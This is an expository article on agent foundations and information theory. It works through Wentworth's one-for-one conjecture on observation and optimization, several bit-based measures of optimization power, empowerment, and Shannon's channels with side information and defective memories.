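# How a Few Bits of Observation Change an Agent's Optimization Power

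## Background: policies, hidden variables and information

In agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they work, optimization means moving the world into states that would otherwise be improbable. *Optimization* (2026), an online reference entry last edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with chess, where predicting that Magnus Carlsen will win a game is much easier than predicting his next move. Steering a game toward a win depends on seeing the board. A champion who had to write down every move before the game began would soon reach a lost position or an illegal move, despite knowing just as much about chess.

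In April 2023, the researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits of information about its environment lets an agent perform at most n more bits of optimization, and asked for a proof or a disproof. We can call this conjecture the one-for-one rule.

Wentworth also posed the question in terms of communication. A sender transmits messages over a noisy line and can see part of the noise in advance, but the receiver cannot. If the sender sees n bits of the noise, can the line carry more than n extra bits per use? The sender corresponds to the agent, and the noise corresponds to a hidden variable, which is a feature of the world that affects what happens and that the agent may or may not observe before acting.

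### The smallest case

Wentworth's first example has three one-bit quantities: an action A, a hidden variable O and an outcome Y. O is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y is the exclusive-or of A and O (Y = A ⊕ O), so it is 0 when A and O match and 1 when they differ.

Suppose first that the agent cannot see O. If it plays A = 0, the outcome Y equals O, which is 1 half the time. If it plays A = 1, Y is the opposite of O, which is also 1 half the time. An agent that plays A = 1 with probability q therefore gets Y = 1 with probability q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½, so no choice of q changes the distribution of Y.

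An agent that sees O can copy it, so that A always matches O and Y is always 0, or play the opposite, so that Y is always 1. It can therefore put the outcome in either half of its range. One observed bit gives the agent one bit of control, the amount allowed by the one-for-one rule.

| Rule for acting | Action if O = 0 | Action if O = 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
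| Always play 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Copy O | 0 | 1 | always 0 |
| Reverse O | 1 | 0 | always 1 |

The same setup appeared in control theory more than twenty years earlier. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) considers a controller that can either leave a bit alone or flip it. This is a controlled-NOT gate, which computes the same exclusive-or. Wentworth's agent wants to be able to produce either outcome on demand, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's controller starts with a system in an uncertain state and tries to make its final state more certain. Flipping an unknown bit leaves it just as unknown, so the controller gains nothing by acting without looking. If it observes the bit first, it can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the bit always ends at 0.

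### Blind and sighted policies

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, or, if the agent randomizes, a probability distribution over actions. Each row of the table above is a policy. A blind policy's action is statistically independent of the hidden variable, while a sighted policy's action depends on it. Control theorists call these open-loop and closed-loop control. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2004) compare an open-loop controller to a throttle or a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever state the system is in.

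The definitions depend on what the agent does, not on what it can sense. An agent that sees well but ignores what it sees follows a blind policy, as does an agent that picks its action by rolling dice. A sighted policy is not necessarily better than a blind one, because every policy does equally well if the agent's actions have no effect on the outcome.

An agent that can observe has many more policies available than a blind one. If there are k possible observations and m possible actions, a deterministic policy assigns one of the m actions to each observation, so there are m^k such policies. A blind agent that does not randomize has only m policies, one for each action. With three observations and four actions, the observing agent has 64 deterministic policies and the blind agent has 4.

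The number of policies grows quickly with the number of observed bits, because n bits can take k = 2^n different values. With two actions, one observed bit gives 2² = 4 policies, two bits give 2⁴ = 16 and three bits give 2⁸ = 256. Ten bits give 2^1024, a number with 309 digits, while the blind agent still has two policies. Having many policies does not by itself give an agent much influence, because different policies can produce the same distribution of outcomes, as the two blind ones do in the exclusive-or case, and an environment may respond to very few of the differences between policies.

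An agent is often easiest to model as choosing a whole policy in advance, then carrying it out mechanically once the observation arrives. Information theorists have long done this. In 1958, Claude Shannon studied a sender who sees the state of a channel before transmitting. *The Role of Side Information in Communication and Data Compression*, a set of lecture slides, describes such a sender as selecting a function from channel states to inputs, which is a policy.

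### Bits, entropy and what an observation reveals

Shannon (1948) introduced the word "bit" in print in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* and credited it to the statistician J. W. Tukey. Learning that an event of probability p has happened conveys log₂(1/p) bits. Learning that a fair coin landed heads conveys log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and learning that a one-in-1,024 event happened conveys 10 bits. Rare events are more informative, and the bits from independent events add up.

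Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

Entropy measures how uncertain X is before anyone observes it, and it is zero only when the result is certain. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands tails only one time in ten has less, about 0.469 bits (0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(10/9)), because heads is usually the right guess. A variable that takes four values with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ has 1.75 bits, against 2 bits if all four were equally likely.

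Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Shannon proved that it never exceeds H(X), the uncertainty before learning Y. However, Scarlett (2025) points out in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university notes on information theory, that a particular value of Y can increase uncertainty about X. For example, suppose a fault occurs 1% of the time, which gives an entropy of about 0.081 bits. An alarm rings whenever there is a fault, and false alarms occur another 1% of the time. When the alarm rings, the probability of a fault is one half, so the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. But the alarm rings only 2% of the time, and when it is silent there is certainly no fault, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02 bits.

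The drop from 0.081 to 0.02, about 0.061 bits, is the mutual information between the alarm and the fault. In general

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the alarm provides as much information about the fault as the fault does about the alarm. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so we can also define a blind policy as one for which I(A;O) = 0.

Mutual information also gives a meaning to "observing n bits" when the sensor is imperfect. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line conveys 919 bits of information a second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information by 0.081 bits per digit. Counting only the correct digits would overstate the rate. It would give 990 bits a second for this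 line and 500 for a line that delivered pure noise, which conveys no information but gets half of its digits right by chance.

The same correction applies to agents. If the agent in the exclusive-or environment has a sensor that misreads O one time in ten, the reading is still one binary digit, but it carries only 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about O. If the agent copies the reading, Y is 0 nine times in ten, and the entropy of the outcome falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. This reduction of 0.531 bits equals the information the sensor supplied.

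### Comparing distributions

An optimizing agent changes the distribution of outcomes, so it is useful to have a number for how different two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. If Q is a fair coin and P is a coin that always lands heads, D(P‖Q) is 1 bit. If P lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.531 bits. Swapping P and Q in this last example gives about 0.737 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the KL divergence when P is the actual joint distribution of two variables and Q is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent.

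### Capacity, and the limits of processing

A channel, in information theory, is anything that turns an input into an output with some probability of each result. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y).

Shannon proved that a sender who codes over long enough blocks can transmit at any rate below the channel's capacity C with as few errors as desired, and that no coding can do this at a rate above C. For a channel that flips each binary digit with probability 0.1, Scarlett gives the capacity as about 0.531 bits per use. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote does much worse, because it cuts the rate to a third and still gets 2.8% of the digits wrong.

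This channel is the exclusive-or environment with a biased hidden variable O, which is 1 with probability 0.1. If an agent cannot see O, the outcome is its action with a 10% chance of a flip, so the outcome can carry at most 0.531 bits of what the agent is trying to express. An agent that sees O can cancel every flip and get the full bit through. Seeing O raises this maximum by 0.469 bits, which is also the entropy of O, the most an agent could learn by observing it.

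One more fact constrains every agent, however clever. Suppose Z depends on X only by way of Y, as a photocopy of a photocopy depends on the original. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, note that knowing Y as well as Z cannot raise the average uncertainty about X, so H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Y,Z). Once Y is known, Z adds nothing about X, so H(X|Y,Z) = H(X|Y). Therefore H(X|Z) ≥ H(X|Y), and subtracting both sides from H(X) gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). If a fair bit passes through the 10% channel twice, two flips cancel 1% of the time, and exactly one flip occurs 18% of the time. The overall error rate is therefore 18%, and the information about the original bit drops from 0.531 bits after the first pass to about 0.320 after the second.

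For an agent, the chain runs from the hidden variable to the sensor reading to the action. If the reading carries n bits about O, the agent's actions can therefore carry at most n bits about O, no matter how long it computes. The inequality limits how closely the action can track the hidden variable, but it does not settle Wentworth's question, because the outcome depends on the hidden variable directly as well as through the action. How much a given degree of tracking affects the outcome depends on how the environment combines the hidden variable and the action.

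The answer also depends on how one measures optimization. Even in the exclusive-or environment, the measures give different results when the hidden bit is biased. If O equals 1 with probability 0.1, observing O adds 0.469 bits of capacity and removes 0.469 more bits of entropy from the outcome. Observing O also raises the best available chance of Y = 0 from 0.9 to 1, but the logarithm of that improvement factor is only 0.152 bits.

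## Ways to measure optimization power in bits

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure that requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes, which can be a simple count if the set is finite. An outcome's score in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all outcomes that are at least as good. If there are eight outcomes, two of them are at least as good as the second best, so an agent that gets the second best scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

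*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, replaces the count with a default distribution p. This gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing, or takes some default action. The score of an outcome x is then

log₂(1/p(outcomes at least as good as x)).

Two bits now means there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well by default, and a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. The change matters because a plain count depends on which outcomes someone lists. One commenter on the review imagined adding a vast number of bad outcomes in which the laws of physics break. A plain count would then give every agent a high score just because physics carried on as usual. Under a realistic default distribution, the extra outcomes have almost no probability and barely affect the score.

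Yudkowsky's score measures how surprising a result would be to someone who believed that no optimizer was at work, so a high score is usually evidence of one. But a commenter pointed out an exception. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result at least that good has only a 1-in-1,024 chance of occurring without one.

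The review scores an action with uncertain results by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes. This average is positive even for an agent that achieves nothing. In the exclusive-or environment, suppose the agent wants Y = 0 but cannot see the hidden bit. Whatever it does, it gets Y = 0 half the time, for 1 bit, and Y = 1 half the time, for 0 bits, so it averages half a bit. Seeing the hidden bit raises the average to 1 bit, a gain of only half a bit. With eight equally likely outcomes, the average score by chance alone is about 1.09 bits.

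The rank measure also does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the agent. An action that always produces the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes averages ½ × log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits. The gamble scores higher even though it is worth 2 on average and the safe action is worth 3.

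*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises the related objection that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. Commenters replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions achieve at least 99% of the maximum value, one bit is enough to reach 99%, and another hundred bits can add at most 1% of the maximum.

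The number of bits measures how hard a solution is to find by chance, which is different from how hard it is to compute. Another commenter compared finding the missing number in a sum with finding inputs that make a logical formula true. If a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, their solutions earn the same number of bits. But the first takes only a subtraction, while no known algorithm solves every case of the second in polynomial time. Computing resources still affect the score indirectly, because a program that runs out of time produces no result. The score therefore describes the whole system, including its hardware and deadline, rather than the algorithm alone.

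A preference order is also hard to apply to a sequence of states. According to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), an order alone lets us find a quantile of the sequence, such as the median state, but not an average. One remedy is to convert ranks into bits. The researcher Alex Altair does this with "absolute optimization", the number of bits needed to describe how far up the order a state is.

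### Narrowing the range of outcomes

Other measures do without preferences and look only at the distribution of outcomes. Entropy reduction is the entropy of the outcome by default minus its entropy when the agent acts:

H(Y by default) − H(Y with the agent).

An agent that turns eight equally likely outcomes into one certain outcome removes 3 bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem on control concerns this kind of reduction. The drawback of this measure is that it doesn't depend on which outcome the agent produces. An agent that always gets the worst of the eight also removes 3 bits.

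Entropy reduction is also small when an agent changes an outcome that was already predictable. A co-author of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. The owner sees only a 1-in-2,048 chance that the room will be tidy without the robot, but with it the room is always tidy. The robot scores log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits on the rank measure. But it can reduce entropy by at most the default entropy, which is only about 0.006 bits because the owner was already nearly certain that the room would be untidy.

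KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing the two distributions directly. If P is the distribution of outcomes with the agent and R is a reference distribution, the agent's optimization is D(P‖R). Wentworth illustrates this with a marble that is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. After someone turns the box on its side and shakes it, the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots on the lower side. Each of these slots now has probability 1/4 instead of 1/16, so the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

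When the reference gives N outcomes equal probability, the KL divergence D(P‖R) equals log₂ N − H(P), which is the entropy reduction. The two measures differ when the reference is uneven. The tidying robot scores 11 bits under KL divergence, as it does under the rank measure. Like entropy reduction, though, KL divergence does not depend on preferences, so confining the marble to the four worst slots would also count as 2 bits.

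### Optimization at a distance

In May 2022, Wentworth proved that optimization measured by KL divergence cannot grow as its effects spread through the world. Let M₀ be the agent's output, M₁ the part of the world it affects directly, M₂ the part that M₁ affects, and so on. Each stage depends on earlier stages only through the one just before it. The theorem compares two distributions over these stages, P with the optimizer at work and R without it. It assumes the environment responds to a given output the same way in both cases.

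Write D(M₀) for the divergence between P and R at stage M₀, and D(M₁|M₀) for the average divergence that remains at M₁ once we know M₀. The divergence for the pair (M₀, M₁) splits up in two ways:

D(M₀) + D(M₁|M₀) = D(M₁) + D(M₀|M₁).

The term D(M₁|M₀) is zero because M₁ depends on M₀ in the same way under P and R. The term D(M₀|M₁) is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. Therefore D(M₀) ≥ D(M₁), and the same argument applies to each later stage.

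For example, suppose the agent sets a bit to 0, and the reference is a fair coin. This is 1 bit of optimization. It falls to 0.531 bits after the bit passes through the 10% channel described earlier, and to 0.320 bits after a second pass.

The inequality is a standard result that Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook presents as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. If the reference distribution is uniform at every stage, the inequality implies that the entropy of the optimized distribution never falls along the chain. The assumption behind the inequality can fail when an agent observes a hidden variable that also affects the outcome, because the agent's action then carries information about how the environment will respond.

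The theorem also limits what an agent can guarantee. Making an event with reference probability r certain takes log₂(1/r) bits at that stage, so the agent's output must carry at least that many. For example, if a video game accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second and a player chooses an hour of inputs in advance, the player's output carries at most 36 million bits relative to random inputs. The player can therefore guarantee only events that have a probability of at least 2^(−36,000,000) under random play.

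Readers of the theorem disputed this choice of reference. When a player walks away from a real game, the game usually receives no inputs. If that is the reference, every key press has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit. One critic argued that if the reference is random inputs, the limit is trivial, because any sequence a player could choose already had some chance of occurring. Others suggested using a player who acts on instinct, without trying to achieve anything, but they did not know how to construct one.

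Wentworth listed several options for the reference, such as uniformly random outputs, a neural network before training, or the first attempts of a search algorithm. He treated the choice among them as a separate problem, like the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from. The inequality holds for any reference under which the environment responds in the same way. However, the number of bits depends on the reference, so a figure for an agent's optimization means little unless we know the reference used.

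### Utility as a code length

Utility functions contain more information than preference orders, because they also show how much an agent would risk for a better outcome. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, found a way to express them in bits. An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes, with about log₂(1/M(x)) bits for an outcome whose probability is M(x). We can therefore choose a distribution M that gives high probability to outcomes with high utility:

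M(x) = 2^u(x)/Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The description of x then has length log₂ Z − u(x). Since Z does not depend on what the agent does, maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description.

Suppose four outcomes have utilities 2, 1, 0 and 0. Then Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and the descriptions take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. An agent that moves the world from one of the worst outcomes to the best saves 2 bits.

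If we double every utility, to 4, 2, 0 and 0, the agent's choices stay the same, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change which gambles it favors. But Z becomes 22, and the descriptions take about 0.46, 2.46, 4.46 and 4.46 bits. The same move from worst to best now saves 4 bits. In general, the number of bits saved equals the gain in expected utility, in whatever units we chose. For this reason, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is mathematically correct but does not provide a useful measure of optimization power.

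These bits also do not measure how far an agent narrows the possibilities. One commenter imagined a world whose state takes 100 bits to describe and an agent that dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of the states. Specifying one of the remaining states takes 99.58 bits, so moving the world into that set narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits. But moving from a disliked state to a liked one shortens the description by 1 bit if the liked states have utility 1 and the others 0, and by 10 bits if the liked states have utility 10.

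Another difficulty is that Z can be infinite when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, and every description is then infinitely long. Wentworth replied that the differences in length can still be finite, and we need only those differences to compare outcomes.

The review also includes an attempt to adapt the rank measure to utilities. This version measures each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then takes the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved. In the earlier example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so it scores log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score. However, adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 raises it to 1.58 bits, even if that outcome has probability zero.

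The same researchers later proved a result that explains much of the difficulty. If the score of an uncertain action must be the average of the scores of its outcomes, and must rise whenever expected utility rises, then the score is expected utility itself, up to a choice of units and zero point. Any other measure must drop one of these requirements.

### From goals to outcomes, and empowerment

Another approach is to treat the agent's goal G as a random variable and measure how much the outcome Y reveals about it, using the mutual information I(G;Y). *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls this "goal revelation" when Y is the whole sequence of states that follows. The mutual information is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, but it can be high even if the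 agent never succeeds. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals, and a machine achieves the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that does not depend on the goal. The outcome carries 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the machine so that each goal produces the result meant for the other, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

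A related measure, empowerment, does not involve goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions A to the later state S of its sensors:

empowerment = max I(A;S),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that in a deterministic world this is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Their example is a maze in which the agent can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions, and can sense its position. In an open area, it can reach 5 squares in one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a dead end it can reach only 2 squares, which gives 1 bit. With two steps in the open there are 25 sequences of actions but only 13 squares to reach, so empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

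Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a property of the agent's body and environment that a particular controller may not fully use. Empowerment can still depend on what the agent knows. In the exclusive-or environment, an agent that can sense the outcome has zero empowerment if it cannot see the hidden bit and 1 bit if it can. Salge and colleagues report more generally that, averaged over situations, an agent that can tell the situations apart has at least as much empowerment as one that cannot.

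The original definition of empowerment assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) describe a later version that lets the agent react to what it observes as it acts. This version replaces mutual information with directed information, which is the sum over all steps of how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation, given the earlier observations.

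High empowerment may be of little use to an agent with a particular goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot that can either give a person control of seven switches unrelated to any of their four possible goals, or let them achieve any of those goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or do nothing at each of three steps, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences and 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals, the person can achieve one of the four at one of the three steps, or none, so there are 13 possible sequences and 3.70 bits of empowerment. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore give them the useless switches. A robot that maximized goal revelation would let them achieve their goals, because goal revelation is 2 bits for that option and 0 for the switches.

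### The observer's prior and the environment's help

Some critics object that the rank measure depends on what an observer believes. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that the better we understand an agent, the less its results surprise us, so a programmer who knew exactly what an algorithm would do could not count it as an optimizer. The tidying robot example was a reply to this objection. The robot's score of 11 bits depends on the owner's beliefs about the room without the robot, not on uncertainty about the robot. If the owner lowered their estimate of the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot to 1 in 4,096, the score would rise to 12 bits.

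A second critic answered that someone who knew everything would know that the robot was going to tidy the room, and could not treat a room without the robot as a real possibility. The reply was to set up two identical messy rooms, put the robot in only one, and compare the results. For repeatable situations, this makes the default largely a matter of fact. It works less well for events that happen only once, and we must decide in advance what counts as part of the agent so that we can remove it.

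The second critic also argued that these measures give the agent credit for help from its environment. Suppose one button creates the best possible world and another, equally easy to press, delivers a taco. If we compare the results with all possible worlds, pressing the first button looks like an enormous feat of optimization. A taco is also easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so an agent's score may depend mostly on where it is.

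A default distribution that fits the situation partly answers this objection. If the agent would otherwise press one of the two buttons at random, choosing the better one counts as just 1 bit. A taco is less likely by default in the desert than in Berkeley, so getting one in the desert counts as more bits. The critic accepted that this might help, but argued that finding the right default was then almost the whole problem.

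A similar question arose about Wentworth's distance theorem. A few lines of code, sent to a remote server, might start a superintelligent AI that transforms the world. The code contains few bits, so by the theorem, its author has done little optimization. Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that the author would have to send more bits to choose the AI's goal from many possible ones.

The measures therefore differ in what we have to specify before we can calculate them:

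| Measure | Preferences or goals | Reference or other input |
|---|---|---|
| Rank measure | A preference order | A default distribution of outcomes |
| Entropy reduction | None | A default distribution of outcomes |
| KL divergence | None | A reference distribution |
| Code length | A utility function, including its units | None |
| Goal-to-outcome information | A set of goals and their probabilities | How the agent acts for each goal, and what results |
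| Empowerment | None | How the agent's sensors respond to its actions |

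## Optimization power as the capacity of a channel from goal to outcome

Wentworth's model of optimization starts by assigning the agent a goal G, chosen at random and independently of the hidden variable O. The agent observes O and picks an action A, which may depend on both G and O. The environment then produces an outcome Y with probability P(Y|A,O). The joint distribution of the four variables is therefore the product of P(O), P(G), P(A|G,O) and P(Y|A,O).

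The environment fixes P(O) and P(Y|A,O), so the only free choice is P(A|G,O), which describes how the agent acts for each goal and observation. Wentworth defines the agent's optimization power as the largest value of I(G;Y) that any such choice can achieve. For a blind agent, A can depend only on G. We can call the two maximums the sighted capacity and the blind capacity. The one-for-one rule then becomes

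sighted capacity − blind capacity ≤ H(O).

The goal is a long string of independent fair bits, so there are always more possible goals than the agent can distinguish through its results. An agent that can produce any of eight outcomes on request has 3 bits of optimization power. One reader found channel capacity a counterintuitive measure of optimization power and asked for further reading, but Wentworth did not know of a good account.

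I(G;Y) is the average, over goals, of the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes the agent produces for that goal and the distribution it produces over all goals together. It is therefore the agent's average KL optimization, with its own mixture of outcomes as the reference distribution.

### Why the outcome alone must reveal the goal

In the communication version of the problem, G is the message, A is the transmitted signal, O is noise that the sender can see, and Y is the output, which is all the receiver sees. For an agent, the receiver is an imaginary onlooker who sees only the outcome and tries to work out the agent's goal. If the agent can steer the world to whatever outcome its goal specifies, the onlooker can work out the goal from the outcome alone.

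Optimization power should be measured by I(G;Y) rather than the conditional mutual information I(G;Y|O), even when the agent observes O, because conditioning on O gives it to the onlooker as well. In the exclusive-or environment with a fair hidden bit, suppose a blind agent has a one-bit goal and plays A = G. The outcome Y = G ⊕ O is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either goal, so I(G;Y) = 0. An onlooker who also knows O can compute Y ⊕ O = G, so I(G;Y|O) = 1 bit. Conditional mutual information therefore gives the maximum score to an agent that has no control over the outcome. A sighted agent also scores 1 bit, so the measure shows no benefit from observing.

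Because the goal is independent of O, conditional mutual information is never smaller than the quantity Wentworth uses:

I(G;Y|O) = I(G;Y) + I(G;O|Y) ≥ I(G;Y).

The formula max I(A;Y|O) is the right choice when the sender and the receiver both know the channel's state. Keshet, Steinberg and Merhav give it as the capacity for that case in their survey, *Channel Coding in the Presence of Side Information*.

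### Removing the goal from the problem

The usual formula for channel capacity does not mention the message. Wentworth removed the goal from the blind agent's problem in the same way.

First, the agent does not need to randomize. If its action depends on a coin toss as well as on G, it can replace the coin with a spare bit of G. The outcome still reveals as much about the bits of G already in use, and may also reveal something about the spare bit, so I(G;Y) cannot fall.

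The action A is now a function of the goal G, so the outcome Y contains no more information about A than about G, and I(A;Y) ≤ I(G;Y). For a blind agent, the goal affects the outcome only through the action, so the data processing inequality also gives I(G;Y) ≤ I(A;Y). The two quantities are therefore equal.

Finally, a long enough string of fair bits can produce any distribution of actions as closely as we like. With three bits there are eight equally likely strings, so assigning three of them to one action and five to another gives probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8. The blind capacity is therefore

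max I(A;Y),

where the maximum is over distributions of A, and the hidden variable is just part of the noise. This is the formula for empowerment, with the outcome in place of the agent's sensors.

The second step fails for a sighted agent. In the exclusive-or environment, a sighted agent can make Y equal G by playing A = G ⊕ O, so the outcome reveals the goal completely. But since O is a fair coin, the action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the goal, which makes it independent of both G and Y. The mutual information between action and outcome is therefore zero, even though the agent fully controls the outcome.

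What the goal does determine is how the agent will respond to each possible observation, which is its policy:

π = (o ↦ A(G,o)).

The policy is a function of G alone, so it is independent of O. Once we know the policy, the goal tells us nothing more about the outcome, because

P(Y|π) = Σ P(o) P(Y|π(o),o).

The argument for the blind agent now works with π in place of A, and the sighted capacity is

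max I(π;Y),

where the maximum is over distributions of policies. A policy that ignores O is still a policy, so the sighted capacity is never below the blind capacity.

The model treats O as random, even though the agent knows O when it acts, because the capacity describes the agent's control over all the situations it might face. The goal determines the policy before O is known, and how reliably that policy leads to a particular outcome then depends on the randomness of O.

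In the exclusive-or environment, suppose the goal selects copying O or reversing it with equal probability. Then H(Y) = 1 and H(Y|π) = 0, so I(π;Y) = 1 bit. No distribution of policies can give more, because Y has only two values. Choosing equally among all four policies would give half a bit, because half of the time the chosen policy would leave both values of Y equally likely.

The model also covers noise that no agent can observe. Suppose the outcome of the exclusive-or environment then passes through the channel that flips one bit in ten. The blind agent's capacity is still zero. The sighted agent can cancel the hidden bit but not the later flips, so its capacity is 0.531 bits.

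### Shannon's channel with a visible state

Wentworth's formula for the sighted agent is the one Shannon found in 1958 for a sender who sees the current state of a channel but not its future states. Shannon showed that this channel has the same capacity as an ordinary channel with a larger input alphabet. Each letter of the new alphabet is a map from states to inputs, which Keshet and colleagues call a strategy and we have been calling a policy. To send a letter, the sender passes it to a device that looks up the current state and transmits the input the map assigns to it.

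The capacity of the new channel is at least achievable on the old one, because the device converts any code for the new channel into a code for the old one with the same probability of error. It is less obvious that the sender cannot do better by remembering earlier states. Suppose the sender uses the channel N times to transmit a message M, and the states O₁, O₂, … are independent of one another. The chain rule for mutual information gives

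I(M;Y₁…Y_N) = Σ I(M;Yₙ|Y₁…Yₙ₋₁) ≤ Σ I(M,O₁…Oₙ₋₁;Yₙ).

The inequality holds because, given the message and the earlier states, the earlier outputs provide no further information about Yₙ. The message and the earlier states together determine how the sender will respond to each possible value of Oₙ. They therefore determine a policy, and this policy is independent of Oₙ. So each term is at most max I(π;Y), and the total is at most N times that.

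Memory of past states is thus useless when the states are independent. Jafar points out in *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* that feedback does not raise the capacity of such a channel either, even though a sender who is told every past output may be able to work out every past state exactly. Information about the present state can therefore raise capacity even when the same information one step later would not.

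The number of policies can be enormous, but Keshet and colleagues report that the sender can reach capacity with at most as many policies as there are possible outputs. An agent with two actions and ten observed bits has 2^1024 policies, but it needs only two of them if the outcome is a single bit. Finding those two may still be difficult, and according to the survey, codes based on policies are hard to build when there are many states.

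The formula also applies to imperfect sensors. If the agent sees only a noisy reading W of the hidden variable O, its policies map readings to actions. We can average over the values of O that remain possible after each reading and treat this uncertainty as ordinary noise. For the sensor that misreads a fair hidden bit one time in ten, the best two policies are to copy the reading and to reverse it, and the sighted capacity equals the 0.531 bits that the sensor supplies.

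### Knowing every state in advance

Some senders know much more than the present state. In 1974, Kuznetsov and Tsybakov studied how much a computer memory can hold when some of its cells are stuck at 0 or 1, whatever anyone writes to them. The writer can find the stuck cells beforehand by filling the memory with ones, reading it back, and doing the same with zeros. The reader does not know which cells are stuck.

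Learning about the stuck cells one at a time does not help the writer. The writer's choice has no effect on a stuck cell, so only the bit it would write to a working cell matters. Every policy for a single cell is therefore equivalent to one that writes that bit whether or not the cell is stuck, and the sighted capacity equals the blind capacity.

Knowing about all the cells in advance does help, because the writer can choose how to represent the whole message. Suppose a memory has three cells, exactly one of which is stuck. The writer can store two bits either unchanged and followed by 0, or flipped and followed by 1. The message 10 becomes 100 or 011. These differ in every cell, so one always agrees with the stuck cell. If the middle cell is stuck at 1, the writer stores 011. The reader sees that the last bit is 1, flips the first two, and recovers 10 without knowing which cell was stuck.

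For a large memory, the writer and reader can agree on a random code. Suppose there are 1,000 cells, of which 100 are stuck, and the message has 890 bits. They assign each of the 2^1000 possible contents at random to one of 2^890 bins, one for each message. About 2^900 contents agree with the stuck cells, so each bin has an average of 2^10 = 1,024 of them. The writer stores any one of these from the message's bin, and the reader recovers the message by looking up which bin it belongs to. The chance that a bin has no suitable contents is negligible.

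If a fraction p of the cells is stuck, half of them at 0 and half at 1, this method can store almost 1 − p bits per cell. *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) distinguishes four cases: the writer, the reader, both or neither know the defects. The table adds the case of a writer who learns about each cell only when they reach it. Here h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

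| Who knows the stuck cells | Capacity in bits per cell | If 10% are stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − h(p/2) | 0.714 |
| Writer, one cell at a time | 1 − h(p/2) | 0.714 |
| Writer, all in advance | 1 − p | 0.9 |
| Reader | 1 − p | 0.9 |
| Writer and reader | 1 − p | 0.9 |

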